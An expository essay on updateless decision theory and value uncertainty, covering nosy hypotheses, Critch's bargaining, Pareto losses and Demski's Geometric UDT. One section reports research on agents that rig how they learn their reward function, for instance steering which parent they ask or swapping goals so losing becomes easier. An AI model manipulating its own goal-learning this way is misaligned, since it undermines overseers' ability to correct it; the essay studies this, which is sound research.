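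A large set of hypotheses might also override the correct one even though each is only slightly nosy. Suppose there are ten equally likely hypotheses with equal stakes, and the evidence proves the tenth. A single rival could override it only with a *k* above 1, which means giving more weight to the world where the tenth is true than to its own. But if the other nine all favour the same alternative action in that world, their contributions add up, so each needs a *k* only slightly above 1/9.

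Nosiness also weakens evidence that is not conclusive. Let *L* be the *likelihood ratio* of an observation, which is how many times more probable the observation is if B is true than if A is true. An updateful agent multiplies the odds of B by *L*. For an updateless agent whose two hypotheses both have nosiness *k*, an action taken after the observation matters to B in two ways. It affects the worlds where B is true, and with weight *k* it affects the worlds where A is true. The same applies to A in reverse. The agent therefore chooses as if the observation had multiplied the odds of B by

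$$\frac{L+k}{1+kL}$$

| Nosiness *k* | Factor when *L* = 9 | Factor when *L* = 1,000 | Factor when the evidence is conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Evidence can change the odds by a factor of at most 1/*k*, however strong it is. In Demski's example, rainbows start with an advantage of 100 to 90, or a factor of 1.11. Evidence for puppies can overcome this only if 1/*k* is larger than 1.11, which means *k* must be below the same threshold of 0.9. More evidence doesn't help once the factor is close to its limit, whereas enough evidence can always persuade an updateful agent with local hypotheses.

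### How a utility function can depend on another world

It isn't obvious that a hypothesis can be nosy. In *Geometric UDT*, a world is an assignment of true or false to every proposition, including ones such as "there is a puppy at this location". A simple puppy-valuing function counts how many of these puppy propositions are true. The machine applies this function only in worlds where humans value puppies, so it seems unable to count puppies in other worlds.

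Demski answers that one world can contain facts about another. In a world where humans value puppies, there may be a true proposition about what the machine would have made if humans had valued rainbows. A utility function can depend on that proposition, just as it depends on propositions about actual puppies.

A simulation of rainbow-world inside puppy-world would supply such facts, and so would a person who thought through in detail what the machine would have done in rainbow-world. Mathematics alone may also supply them. If mathematical propositions are true or false, then some of them describe computations that closely model rainbow-world, including the machine and its choices. For this reason, Demski considers nosiness "quite difficult to rule out".

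His simplest example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules and a starting pattern determine everything that follows, whether or not anyone runs the game. A hypothesis can be local if it assigns value only to the patterns on actual screens, but it is nosy if it also assigns value to puppy-like structures in the game as an abstract mathematical object.

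Most mathematical facts of this kind would not affect the machine's choice, because nothing it does changes them. The exceptions are the results of computations that contain a good model of the machine. The machine's policy determines what the modelled machine does, so choosing a policy also determines those results.

A utility function can also depend on another world indirectly, without assigning any value to it. Suppose that in puppy-world the predictor Omega simulates rainbow-world, then creates or destroys real puppies according to what the simulated machine does. Even if the puppy hypothesis assigns value only to real puppies in its own world, their number depends on the machine's policy for rainbow-world. This dependence comes from the agent's beliefs about Omega. An updateless agent may therefore not follow evidence about a set of values even when those values are local in content.

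### Do nosy values make sense?

*Geometric UDT* credits the LessWrong user Diffractor with discovering and naming "nosy neighbors". The idea appears earlier in the comments on *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018), Demski's post about theorems that justify maximizing expected utility. Demski described an agent that is unsure whether vegetarianism or meat-eating is right. Under a local vegetarian hypothesis, eating meat is bad only in worlds where vegetarianism is right, while under a nosy one it is also bad in worlds where eating meat is fine.

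The user cousin_it doubted that anyone could reasonably have such values. cousin_it imagined a believer who is grateful to Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, and who now concludes that eating cows would have been wrong even if Zeus had revealed that they had no feelings. This seemed "irrational and not worth modeling" to cousin_it.

Diffractor accepted this description but disagreed with the verdict. Suppose the inhabitants of some mathematical universe decided that torture is good. Diffractor saw no obvious failure of rationality in hoping that a stray cosmic ray reverses the values of an agent there. In practice, though, an updateless agent with such hypotheses in its prior will act in each world on a weighted sum of all their utility functions, with more weight on those for which that world matters more. Diffractor therefore concluded that it would be a bad idea to include such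 hypotheses when building an updateless agent.

In response, cousin_it changed the example. Suppose a computer called HAL reports that cows have feelings, and the listener concludes that eating them would have been wrong even if HAL had malfunctioned and reported the opposite. This reasoning is sound and doesn't require nosy values. The cows in the malfunction case do have feelings, so eating them there is already wrong under a local hypothesis. The agent has fallible evidence about which kind of world it is in.

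Only the report differs between worlds in HAL's story, while in Zeus's, if he is truthful, the cows themselves differ. Many convictions that seem nosy may be like HAL's case. A person who insists that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone had taught them may mean only that teaching can be mistaken. This doesn't account for values like those in Diffractor's example, which apply even to a world where the facts about value are supposed to be different.

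Demski was unsure whether such values are rational, and he wanted to know whether combining updateless choice with learning about values inevitably gives them this effect on the agent. When the subject came up again in 2024, the reader with the two-envelope example asked what a nosy hypothesis would mean there. It seemed to require that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does, or that someone values paperclips even in a world where they value staples.

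Demski suggested a more careful wording for the second case. A person who values paperclips might also value those that a counterfactual version of them, who doesn't value paperclips, would make. He added that his argument doesn't depend on whether this is sensible, because a broad prior contains many hypotheses that make no sense, and the agent may be unable to identify them without first learning something. His parallel for ordinary beliefs was a hypothesis about a world where events depend heavily on what happens in other worlds. He noted that someone who thinks nosy hypotheses always make sense could regard the whole problem as a counterfactual mugging and be content with what an updateless agent does.

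We could avoid the problem by giving nosy hypotheses a prior probability of zero. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* proposed something close to this, in which the machine would prefer its own outputs to match the values it observes and have no preference about what happens elsewhere. Demski keeps nosy hypotheses because human values may themselves be nosy, in which case the agent would have ruled out the truth from the start. Another commenter objected to his other name for local hypotheses, "nice neighbors", because a neighbour who doesn't care whether everyone nearby is being tortured is not nice.

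In 2018, Demski also passed on a suggestion that the effect might be limited, because caring about other worlds works like a belief in them. A hypothesis that gives some of its concern to other worlds would have less left for its own. Whether this helps depends on the stakes. Suppose each hypothesis has a fixed total of concern to distribute, only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy, and the stakes are 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. Rainbows then win in puppy-world only if the rainbow hypothesis gives that world more than 90% of its concern. If the stakes are 100 and 10, just over 10% is enough. If both hypotheses are equally nosy, the limit makes no difference, because it reduces every score by the same factor.

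### Parties with different beliefs

Critch's work on bargaining over a shared machine supports the comparison between caring and believing. Critch considered two parties with different utility functions and different beliefs who must agree on a policy for a machine that will act for both. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that if the parties share the same beliefs, a *Pareto optimal* policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for the other, maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch showed that fixed weights are not enough when the parties' beliefs differ.

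In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects a utility of 20. If instead it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob.

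A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot do this. It always gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, splits the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two options and could use the colour to break the tie, but then one party expects at most 20.

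The policy worth 27 to each is in effect a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell compare it to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. His birth year may not affect any decision either of them has to make, but whoever is holding the money needs to know it to pay the winner.

The general result is that a Pareto-optimal policy must settle bets of this kind. After the machine has taken actions *a* and observed *o*, it chooses its next action to maximize

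$$w_1P_1(o\mid a)\,E_1[U_1]+w_2P_2(o\mid a)\,E_2[U_2]$$

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights. *P*₁(*o* | *a*) is the probability the first party assigned to those observations, and *E*₁[*U*₁] is the utility that party would expect from the action, given the same history. The machine therefore uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party, and gives more weight to the party that predicted the observations better. With equal starting weights, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10.

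Because the machine may choose at random between policies, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex region, and every Pareto-optimal point in that region maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities. The proof treats the weights as the probabilities of an imaginary coin that selects one of the two parties. The world then works as that party believes, and that party's utility function applies. Maximizing the weighted sum is therefore the same as maximizing expected utility in a single POMDP with the coin as part of its hidden state. Bellman's principle applies to that POMDP, and Bayes' rule determines how the weights change.

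Each side of the coin is in effect a hypothesis about values. Desai, Critch and Russell note in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that the machine's probability for each side equals its probability that the corresponding utility function is "correct". So a policy chosen entirely in advance behaves as if it were learning about values. Critch calls the coin a fiction and acknowledges that philosophers often regard mixing "is" and "ought" like this as a type error. But he suggests that a person who acts on such a mixture might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

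The theorem also shows what nosiness does to a hypothesis. When *k* is 1, the value of a policy under a hypothesis is

$$V_i(\pi)=\sum_o\big[P(o\mid A)+P(o\mid B)\big]\,u_i(\pi(o))$$

This is twice what a party who thought worlds A and B were equally likely would expect from the policy. Two fully nosy hypotheses are therefore equivalent to two parties who share beliefs and disagree only about what is valuable. Such parties have nothing to bet on, so the weights never change. When *k* is 0.5, each hypothesis is equivalent to a party who assigns a probability of two thirds to its own world and one third to the other. Conclusive evidence then favours one party over the other by a factor of only two, as in the table above. Evidence about values changes an updateless agent's behaviour only to the extent that the hypotheses, treated as parties, disagree about what the agent will observe.

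In 2018, Desai and colleagues demonstrated the shift in weights with a simulated agent on a small grid. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a move fails 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successful moves, which are about six times as likely under the first party's beliefs, it turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party's weight fell to zero.

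They also estimated the reward the losing party would expect at each step, by running 100 simulations of the world as that party believed it to be. In the first trial, the second party's expected reward stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. They measured this because a party who expects to lose may be tempted to end the cooperation.

A commenter on *Complete Class* asked whether people with unusual preferences and inaccurate beliefs would eventually lose all influence in Critch's system. Demski confirmed that they would, and thought this might be "too harsh", since people who receive no cooperation have no reason to offer any. But he also pointed out that a rule against betting away all their influence would restrict people's freedom, and that they would look for ways around it. Giving new influence to those who had lost theirs would weaken the incentive to bet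 sensibly. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), where the grid experiment appeared, raised the related objection that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else, and that they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the machine to use.

These objections apply differently to value hypotheses. An agent with uncertain values already knows what each hypothesis predicts, so nobody has to report their beliefs. The harshness depends on whether the losing side still has something at stake. If the cake looks green, Alice is still there and gets none. When the agent stops acting on a local hypothesis that the evidence has refuted, nothing is lost by that hypothesis's standards. The case of a nosy hypothesis is like Alice's, because the hypothesis still assigns value to what happens in the world where the agent has stopped acting on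 it.

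## How can choices made after updating be worse for every hypothesis?

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski writes that bargaining between hypotheses yields a Pareto-optimal policy, "unlike the updateful policy". If he is right, an agent that updates may follow one policy even though another is better under some hypothesis and worse under none. This is a stronger criticism than the counterfactual mugging supports, since refusing to pay Omega at least saves $100 when the coin lands tails. Demski gives no example of such a policy, and his problem of puppies and rainbows does not provide one.

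### Why puppies and rainbows is not an example

With local hypotheses, a machine that updates makes whatever humans value, and no policy does better under either hypothesis. When both hypotheses are fully nosy, the four policies have these values:

| Policy | Value under the rainbow hypothesis | Value under the puppy hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 |
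| Make what humans value in each world | 100 | 90 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 100 | 90 |

All four pairs lie on one straight line:

$$\frac{V_{\text{rainbow}}}{200}+\frac{V_{\text{puppy}}}{180}=1$$

Lotteries between the policies only reach other points on the same line, so any change that raises one value lowers the other. Both the updateful policy, at (100, 90), and the updateless policy, at (200, 0), are therefore Pareto-optimal. The updateless policy has the higher average because it scores 100 more than the updateful policy under one hypothesis and 90 less under the other.

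The pairs fall on a line because a universe of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe of puppies is worth 90 in either world. Only the number of universes of each kind matters, so the machine gains nothing by choosing where to make them.

### An exchange that is better under both hypotheses

Suppose instead that the two worlds have different resources, but both hypotheses are still fully nosy. In rainbow-world, the machine can make rainbows worth 300 under the rainbow hypothesis or puppies worth 120 under the puppy hypothesis. In puppy-world, it can make rainbows worth 450 or puppies worth 60. Each world is now the better place to make what humans in the other world value. The table gives the value under the rainbow hypothesis first and under the puppy hypothesis second.

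| | Makes puppies in puppy-world | Makes rainbows in puppy-world |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes rainbows in rainbow-world** | 300, 60 | 750, 0 |
| **Makes puppies in rainbow-world** | 0, 180 | 450, 120 |

A machine that updates on conclusive evidence makes what humans value in each world, whether it uses updateful EDT or Thompson sampling. It gets 300 under the rainbow hypothesis and 60 under the puppy hypothesis. If it did the opposite in each world, it would get 450 and 120, which is better under both hypotheses, so Demski's charge is correct here.

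An updateless machine with even odds avoids this loss, but it doesn't make the exchange either. It makes rainbows in both worlds, because (750, 0) averages 375 and (450, 120) averages 285. That policy is Pareto-optimal but scores zero under the puppy hypothesis. Avoiding Pareto losses doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal policy to choose, and Demski proposes to settle that by bargaining.

To see how special these numbers are, write *r* for the value of rainbows and *p* for the value of puppies, with a subscript for the world where the machine makes them. Starting from the updateful policy, the machine can shift a little probability towards puppies in rainbow-world and a little towards rainbows in puppy-world. Some combination of these shifts is better under both hypotheses whenever

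$$r_{R}\,p_{P}<r_{P}\,p_{R}$$

In the exchange example, the left side is 300 × 60 = 18,000 and the right side is 450 × 120 = 54,000. In Demski's example, both sides are 9,000, so the example is on the boundary. If puppies made in rainbow-world were worth 91 instead of 90, doing the opposite in each world would give (100, 91), a small Pareto improvement.

Economists call this condition comparative advantage. It can hold even if puppy-world is the worse place to make rainbows. Suppose rainbows there are worth 250 and the other figures stay the same. A complete exchange would give (250, 120), which is worse under the rainbow hypothesis. But if the machine always makes rainbows in puppy-world and makes puppies in rainbow-world with probability 2/3, the result is (350, 80), which is better than (300, 60) under both hypotheses.

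Exchange is possible in fewer cases when the hypotheses are only partly nosy. If each hypothesis gives the other world a weight of *k*, both factors on the right side are multiplied by *k*, so the exchange example works only if *k*² exceeds 1/3, or *k* exceeds about 0.58. If either hypothesis is local, the right side is zero and no exchange is possible. A Pareto loss of this kind therefore requires both hypotheses to be nosy, whereas a single nosy hypothesis can lead an updateless agent to ignore the other.

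The same loss can occur without any difference between the worlds if a compromise action is available. Take Demski's original figures and suppose the machine can also fill a universe with puppies playing under rainbows, achieving 60% of what is at stake under each hypothesis. Doing this in both worlds is worth 120 under the rainbow hypothesis and 108 under the puppy hypothesis, compared with 100 and 90 for the updateful policy. But a machine that knows it is in rainbow-world makes rainbows, because they are worth 100 and the compromise is worth only 60. In general, two equally nosy hypotheses both do better with the compromise if it achieves more than 1/(1 + *k*) of the stakes.

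It is hard to judge whether real worlds would differ in a way that favours exchange. Diminishing returns are one reason to expect that they would. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, asks how agents in distant parts of a very large universe could benefit each other's values. He imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can add 1 to its own utility, or add 100 to the utility of distant agents who also value things like art and science. Similarly, humans who value puppies may already have bred so many that another billion matter little. But they may also have become very good at breeding them, which would make puppies easy to produce in puppy-world and favour the updateful policy. Updating with nosy hypotheses makes a Pareto loss possible, but whether one occurs depends on the details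 of the worlds.

### A prisoner's dilemma between possible selves

After updating, the machine in rainbow-world is certain that the rainbow hypothesis is true, so puppies have no value for it. Making rainbows adds 300, whatever it would have done in puppy-world. Likewise, making puppies in puppy-world adds 60, whatever it would have done in rainbow-world. Each of the machine's two possible selves therefore has a best action that doesn't depend on the other's choice, but when both take their best actions, both do worse than if neither had.

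This has the structure of the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, although both do better if neither informs than if both do. The four outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 750, 450, 300 and 0 to the self in rainbow-world, and 180, 120, 60 and 0 to the self in puppy-world. Both selves rank the exchange second and the updateful policy third.

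The two selves never both exist, unlike the two prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can gain from the other only because the hypotheses are nosy, so anyone who finds nosy values unintelligible can also dismiss the loss.

A symmetric version of the counterfactual mugging has the same structure without nosy values. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides always ends up with $9,900, while one that refuses on both ends up with nothing. If heads and tails stood for two value hypotheses, refusing would be worse under each. This undermines the simple argument that an agent should update because possibilities it has ruled out can't matter to it. It doesn't settle the original mugging, though, because in the symmetric version the agent's disposition to pay earns money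 in the actual world. An agent that cares only about the actual world can therefore pay in the symmetric version and still refuse in the original.

Prisoners could escape their dilemma by signing a binding agreement beforehand. The machine's obvious equivalent is to bind itself to a policy before it looks at which world it is in. But if it chooses that policy by expected utility, it will bind itself to making rainbows everywhere, as the updateless machine does. When it makes that choice, it isn't yet either of the two selves, and nobody represents the interests of the self in puppy-world.

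We can also describe the failure using the weights that Critch and Russell place on the parties who share a machine. Fully nosy hypotheses are like parties with the same beliefs, so their weights should never change. But the updateful machine gives all the weight to rainbows in one world and all of it to puppies in the other.

No fixed weights would produce the same behaviour. Let *w* be the weight on the rainbow hypothesis and 1 − *w* the weight on the puppy hypothesis. Making rainbows in rainbow-world requires 300*w* to be at least 120(1 − *w*), so *w* must be at least 0.29. Making puppies in puppy-world requires 60(1 − *w*) to be at least 450*w*, so *w* can be at most 0.12. With Demski's figures, both limits equal 9/19. A machine with that weight is indifferent in both worlds, so matching the humans in each was acceptable in his example.

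The robot that always split Alice and Bob's cake made the opposite error by keeping the weights fixed when the two disagreed about what it would observe. A machine can also make both parties worse off by changing the weights when they agree about what it will observe.

### When the choice in one world is evidence about the other

The dilemma depends on the assumption that the machine's choice in one world is no evidence about its choice in the other. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts such evidence, so without this assumption, an agent using updateful EDT might make the exchange.

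Suppose that by making puppies in rainbow-world, the machine raises its probability that it would have made rainbows in puppy-world by *d*. It gives up 300 and expects to gain 450*d*, so it makes puppies if *d* is more than 2/3. In puppy-world, it gives up 60 and expects to gain 120*d*, so it makes rainbows if *d* is more than 1/2. If *d* is above 2/3 in both worlds, an updateful agent gets (450, 120). If *d* is between 1/2 and 2/3, the machine seems to have a reason to make rainbows in puppy-world, but no reason to make puppies in rainbow-world. If the machine in puppy-world can work out what it would do in rainbow-world, it will expect nothing in return for rainbows and make puppies.

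Oesterheld explains this kind of cooperation with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and reply separately. Each can cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or defect, which earns the defector $5. If everyone defects, each gets $5, and if everyone cooperates, each gets $38. Defecting earns a participant $5 more whatever the others do. But the participants also read in the letter that they think alike about strange problems like this one, so a participant who decides to cooperate has reason to expect that others will too. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality". With nineteen others, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if it raises the probability that each of them cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The exchange between worlds needs a much stronger correlation because each self has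 only one partner.

It is unclear whether the correlation is strong enough. The two selves run the same program and face similar problems, so they have more in common than most pairs of people. But they have different evidence about values, and an updateful agent bases its choice on that evidence. Oesterheld argues that differences between near-copies do little to weaken the correlation as long as they don't affect how the copies reason, but this difference may affect it. He also doubts that correlations between people are often as strong as his thought experiments assume.

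Learning about the others' choices can also weaken the correlation, a point Oesterheld sums up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In another of his examples, a participant is about to post a card marked "cooperate" when a postal worker, who has become almost perfect at predicting replies, reveals that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice now gives almost no further evidence about the others, so evidential decision theory recommends defecting. If everyone hears such a prediction, everyone has reason to defect, even if the prediction is that all the others will cooperate. They are all worse off for having the information, although each of them can use it.

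If the machine can simulate the other world and read the result, the simulation plays the same role as the postal worker. Once the machine knows what it would have made in puppy-world, its choice in rainbow-world is no longer evidence about that, and updateful EDT makes rainbows. Oesterheld proposes committing to cooperate before hearing the prediction, or more generally choosing on the basis of what one knew earlier. His participants know whose bank balance they care about when they commit, but a machine that is uncertain about its values doesn't know what it cares about, so choosing on the basis of its earlier knowledge leads it to make rainbows everywhere.

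The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of later work calls Oesterheld's proposal "evidential cooperation in large worlds". It concerns agents that actually exist somewhere. Applying it to a self that exists only as a possibility, or inside a simulation, requires the further assumption that the hypothesis values what that self would do.

### Thompson sampling can lose even with local hypotheses

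So far, every Pareto loss has depended on some connection between worlds. Thompson sampling doesn't need one. Suppose two local hypotheses have equal priors, each is worth 1 if the agent serves it and 0 otherwise, and a signal names the true one 90% of the time. After the signal, the named hypothesis has a posterior of 0.9, so a Thompson sampler serves it with probability 0.9. Whichever hypothesis is true, its expected utility is

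$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

An agent that always follows the signal gets 0.90 under each hypothesis. The Thompson sampler gets 0.08 less under both because it acts against the signal a tenth of the time, and the signal is usually right. For a signal with accuracy *s*, the loss is (1 − *s*)(2*s* − 1), which is zero when the signal is useless or perfect and largest, at 0.125, when *s* is 0.75.

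The loss also occurs when one hypothesis is much more probable than the other. In the earlier case, Thompson sampling gave the majority 0.963 and the minority 0.290. The agent could have given both more by never serving the minority after a signal for the majority and serving it 35% of the time after a signal for the minority. The majority would then get 0.965 and the minority 0.315.

If an agent moves one percentage point of probability to the minority after a signal for the majority, the majority loses 0.9 points and the minority gains 0.1. If it makes the same move after a signal for the minority, the majority loses only 0.1 and the minority gains 0.9. Thompson sampling moves probability to the minority after both signals. An agent that wants to protect an improbable hypothesis should move probability to it mainly after observations that favour it.

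A Thompson sampler also loses expected utility by never choosing compromises. With no evidence and equal priors, it chooses the best option for each hypothesis half of the time, for an expected utility of 0.5 under each. A compromise worth 0.8 under both would be better by 0.3 whichever hypothesis is true. Feedback over repeated choices might make up for these single-choice losses.

Updateful EDT takes the compromise and follows the signal. More generally, it is Pareto-optimal when every hypothesis is local and has a positive prior, as long as the policy doesn't affect what the agent will observe or which hypothesis is true. Under these conditions, it maximizes prior expected utility, as an updateless agent does. If another policy did better under one hypothesis and no worse under the others, it would have higher prior expected utility, so updateful EDT would not have chosen the policy it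 did. The priors have to be positive because a hypothesis with a prior of zero adds nothing to prior expected utility. If two actions tied under all the other hypotheses, the agent might take the one that was worse under the zero-prior hypothesis.

This guarantee is limited. In the majority and minority case, updateful EDT gives the majority 1 and the minority 0, which is Pareto-optimal because giving the minority any share would leave the majority with less. But the guarantee does mean that Demski's charge against "the updateful policy" depends on which updateful policy he means. He allows either updateful EDT or Thompson sampling as the baseline for bargaining. If the hypotheses are local, bargaining can improve on Thompson sampling for all of them, but it cannot improve on updateful EDT for any of them without making another worse off.

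### When the agent can influence what it learns

In all these cases, the agent's actions can't change which values are correct. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and studies agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. The goal is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations.

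In their main example, a child chooses a career by asking a parent, and the answer becomes the child's goal. The reward is 10 if the goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor, because they assume banking is easier. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| Parent the child asks | Value under the banker reward function | Value under the doctor reward function | Goal the child ends up with | Value under that goal |
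|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions. But the child ranks each option by the goal it will have afterwards, compares 9 with 1, and asks the mother. In general, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

where *h* is a complete history and *P*(*R* | *h*) is the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function *R* after that history. The policy affects this sum through the results it achieves and through the reward function that measures them. An agent can therefore accept worse results in return for an easier standard.

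Armstrong and colleagues say such a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty*. There is another policy whose worst possible history is better than this policy's best, under every reward function the agent might learn. This is more severe than the Pareto losses above, which are losses on average.

They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. They prove that if the process is not riggable, the agent's best policy never sacrifices reward with certainty. If it is riggable, one can always replace the original reward functions with others, without changing how the agent learns, so that the best policy makes such a sacrifice.

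An agent can still manipulate a process that it can't rig. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. The swap leaves each goal with a probability of one half, so the average reward function doesn't change. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

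The stronger condition is that the process should be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the agent learns it by learning those facts. If the child's parents always agree, asking either one reveals which career is right. Demski's way of representing uncertain values meets this condition because he treats the correct values as a fact about the world. The child's mistake and the failed exchange therefore have different causes. The child's reward functions are local, because they score only the history that happens, and the loss comes from influence over learning. The machine in the exchange can't influence which hypothesis is true, so its loss comes from nosiness instead.

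However, updateful EDT can make a choice like the child's even when values are facts. Suppose that only people for whom banking is the right career ask their mothers, and only people for whom medicine is the right career ask their fathers. Whom someone asks is then evidence about the correct values, although it doesn't affect them. Evidential decision theory again compares 9 with 1 and recommends asking the mother. Causal decision theory recommends asking the father, since that is better by 1 whatever the facts are. With local hypotheses, updateful EDT is certain to avoid Pareto losses only if the agent's actions are not evidence about which hypothesis is true.

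Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid. Money worth 10 to a banker lay one step north of the start, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lay one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They compared a standard agent, which adopted the goal named by the first parent it asked, with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. They scored both agents using the mother's answer as the correct goal.

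| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent learns to do | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks neither and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
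| Parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its goal changes only if it asks her. The visit takes four extra moves, which is a loss under both reward functions. In the second row, the agent avoids asking because the answer would leave it with a goal worth only 1. If it doesn't ask, it continues to weight the goals equally, and under that weighting the money is worth about 5.

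The counterfactual agent does better because its actions can't change which reward function is correct. In general, designers can build such an agent by fixing a default policy and defining the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. For example, an agent might pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

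This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers have to decide in advance which default counts and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to use. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process humans can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the protection is hardest to get where people most want to be able to correct the agent later.

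## Can bargaining between hypotheses recover the loss without silencing any of them?

In the exchange example, a machine that updates gets 300 under the rainbow hypothesis and 60 under the puppy hypothesis, although another policy would have given 450 and 120. An updateless machine avoids this loss by making rainbows everywhere, which is worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis. Demski's Geometric UDT is meant to avoid both results. The agent chooses its policy in advance, as if its value hypotheses were negotiating over which policy to adopt, and the policy must do at least as well under each hypothesis as updating would.

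### The procedure

The agent first divides its prior into value hypotheses and calculates the value *V*ᵢ(π) of each policy under each hypothesis. It then works out what it would do if it updated, using either updateful EDT or Thompson sampling. This is the *baseline policy*, π_b. Demski calls it the BATNA (best alternative to negotiated agreement), and bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point. A hypothesis's *gain* from a policy is the policy's value under that hypothesis minus the baseline's value. The agent discards every policy that gives any hypothesis a negative gain. From the rest, it chooses the policy with the largest product of gains:

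$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\prod_i\big[V_i(\pi)-V_i(\pi_b)\big]\quad\text{subject to } V_i(\pi)\ge V_i(\pi_b)\text{ for every } i$$

It then follows this policy whatever it observes, as any updateless agent would.

*Geometric UDT* also offers a version that uses the prior probability of each hypothesis as an exponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\prod_i\big[V_i(\pi)-V_i(\pi_b)\big]^{P(H_i)}$$

Because the gains are multiplied, proportional changes matter rather than absolute ones. In the plain version, doubling a gain of 10 raises the product as much as doubling a gain of 1,000. If any hypothesis gains nothing, the product is zero, so the agent prefers any policy under which every hypothesis gains something.

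John Nash proposed this rule for bargaining between two people in 1950. He showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions when the parties can use lotteries:

- The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- Parties in identical positions gain equally.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of anyone's utility scale.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

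The third condition means that the bargaining doesn't require a common scale for the hypotheses' utility functions. Updateful EDT still needs one to calculate a baseline.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt applied the version with exponents to an agent unsure which moral theory is right. They note that people have questioned Nash's fourth condition, because the best outcome a party could have hoped for may affect what it should settle for. Demski says he chose Nash's solution "mostly out of habit" and is open to others.

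### Applying it to the exchange

The baseline in the exchange example is (300, 60), with the value under the rainbow hypothesis first.

| Policy | Gain under the rainbow hypothesis | Gain under the puppy hypothesis | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans value in each world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 450 | −60 | Not allowed |
| Always make puppies | −300 | 120 | Not allowed |
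| Make the opposite in each world | 150 | 60 | 9,000 |

No lottery gives a larger product of gains. For example, mixing the last policy with a 10% chance of always making rainbows would give gains of 180 and 48, whose product is 8,640. The machine therefore makes the full exchange and gets (450, 120). Bargaining recovers the loss from updating, but at even odds the resulting policy has a lower prior expected utility than the updateless policy.

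The full exchange isn't always available. In the earlier variant where it would be worse than the baseline under the rainbow hypothesis, the partial exchange worth (350, 80) gives the largest product.

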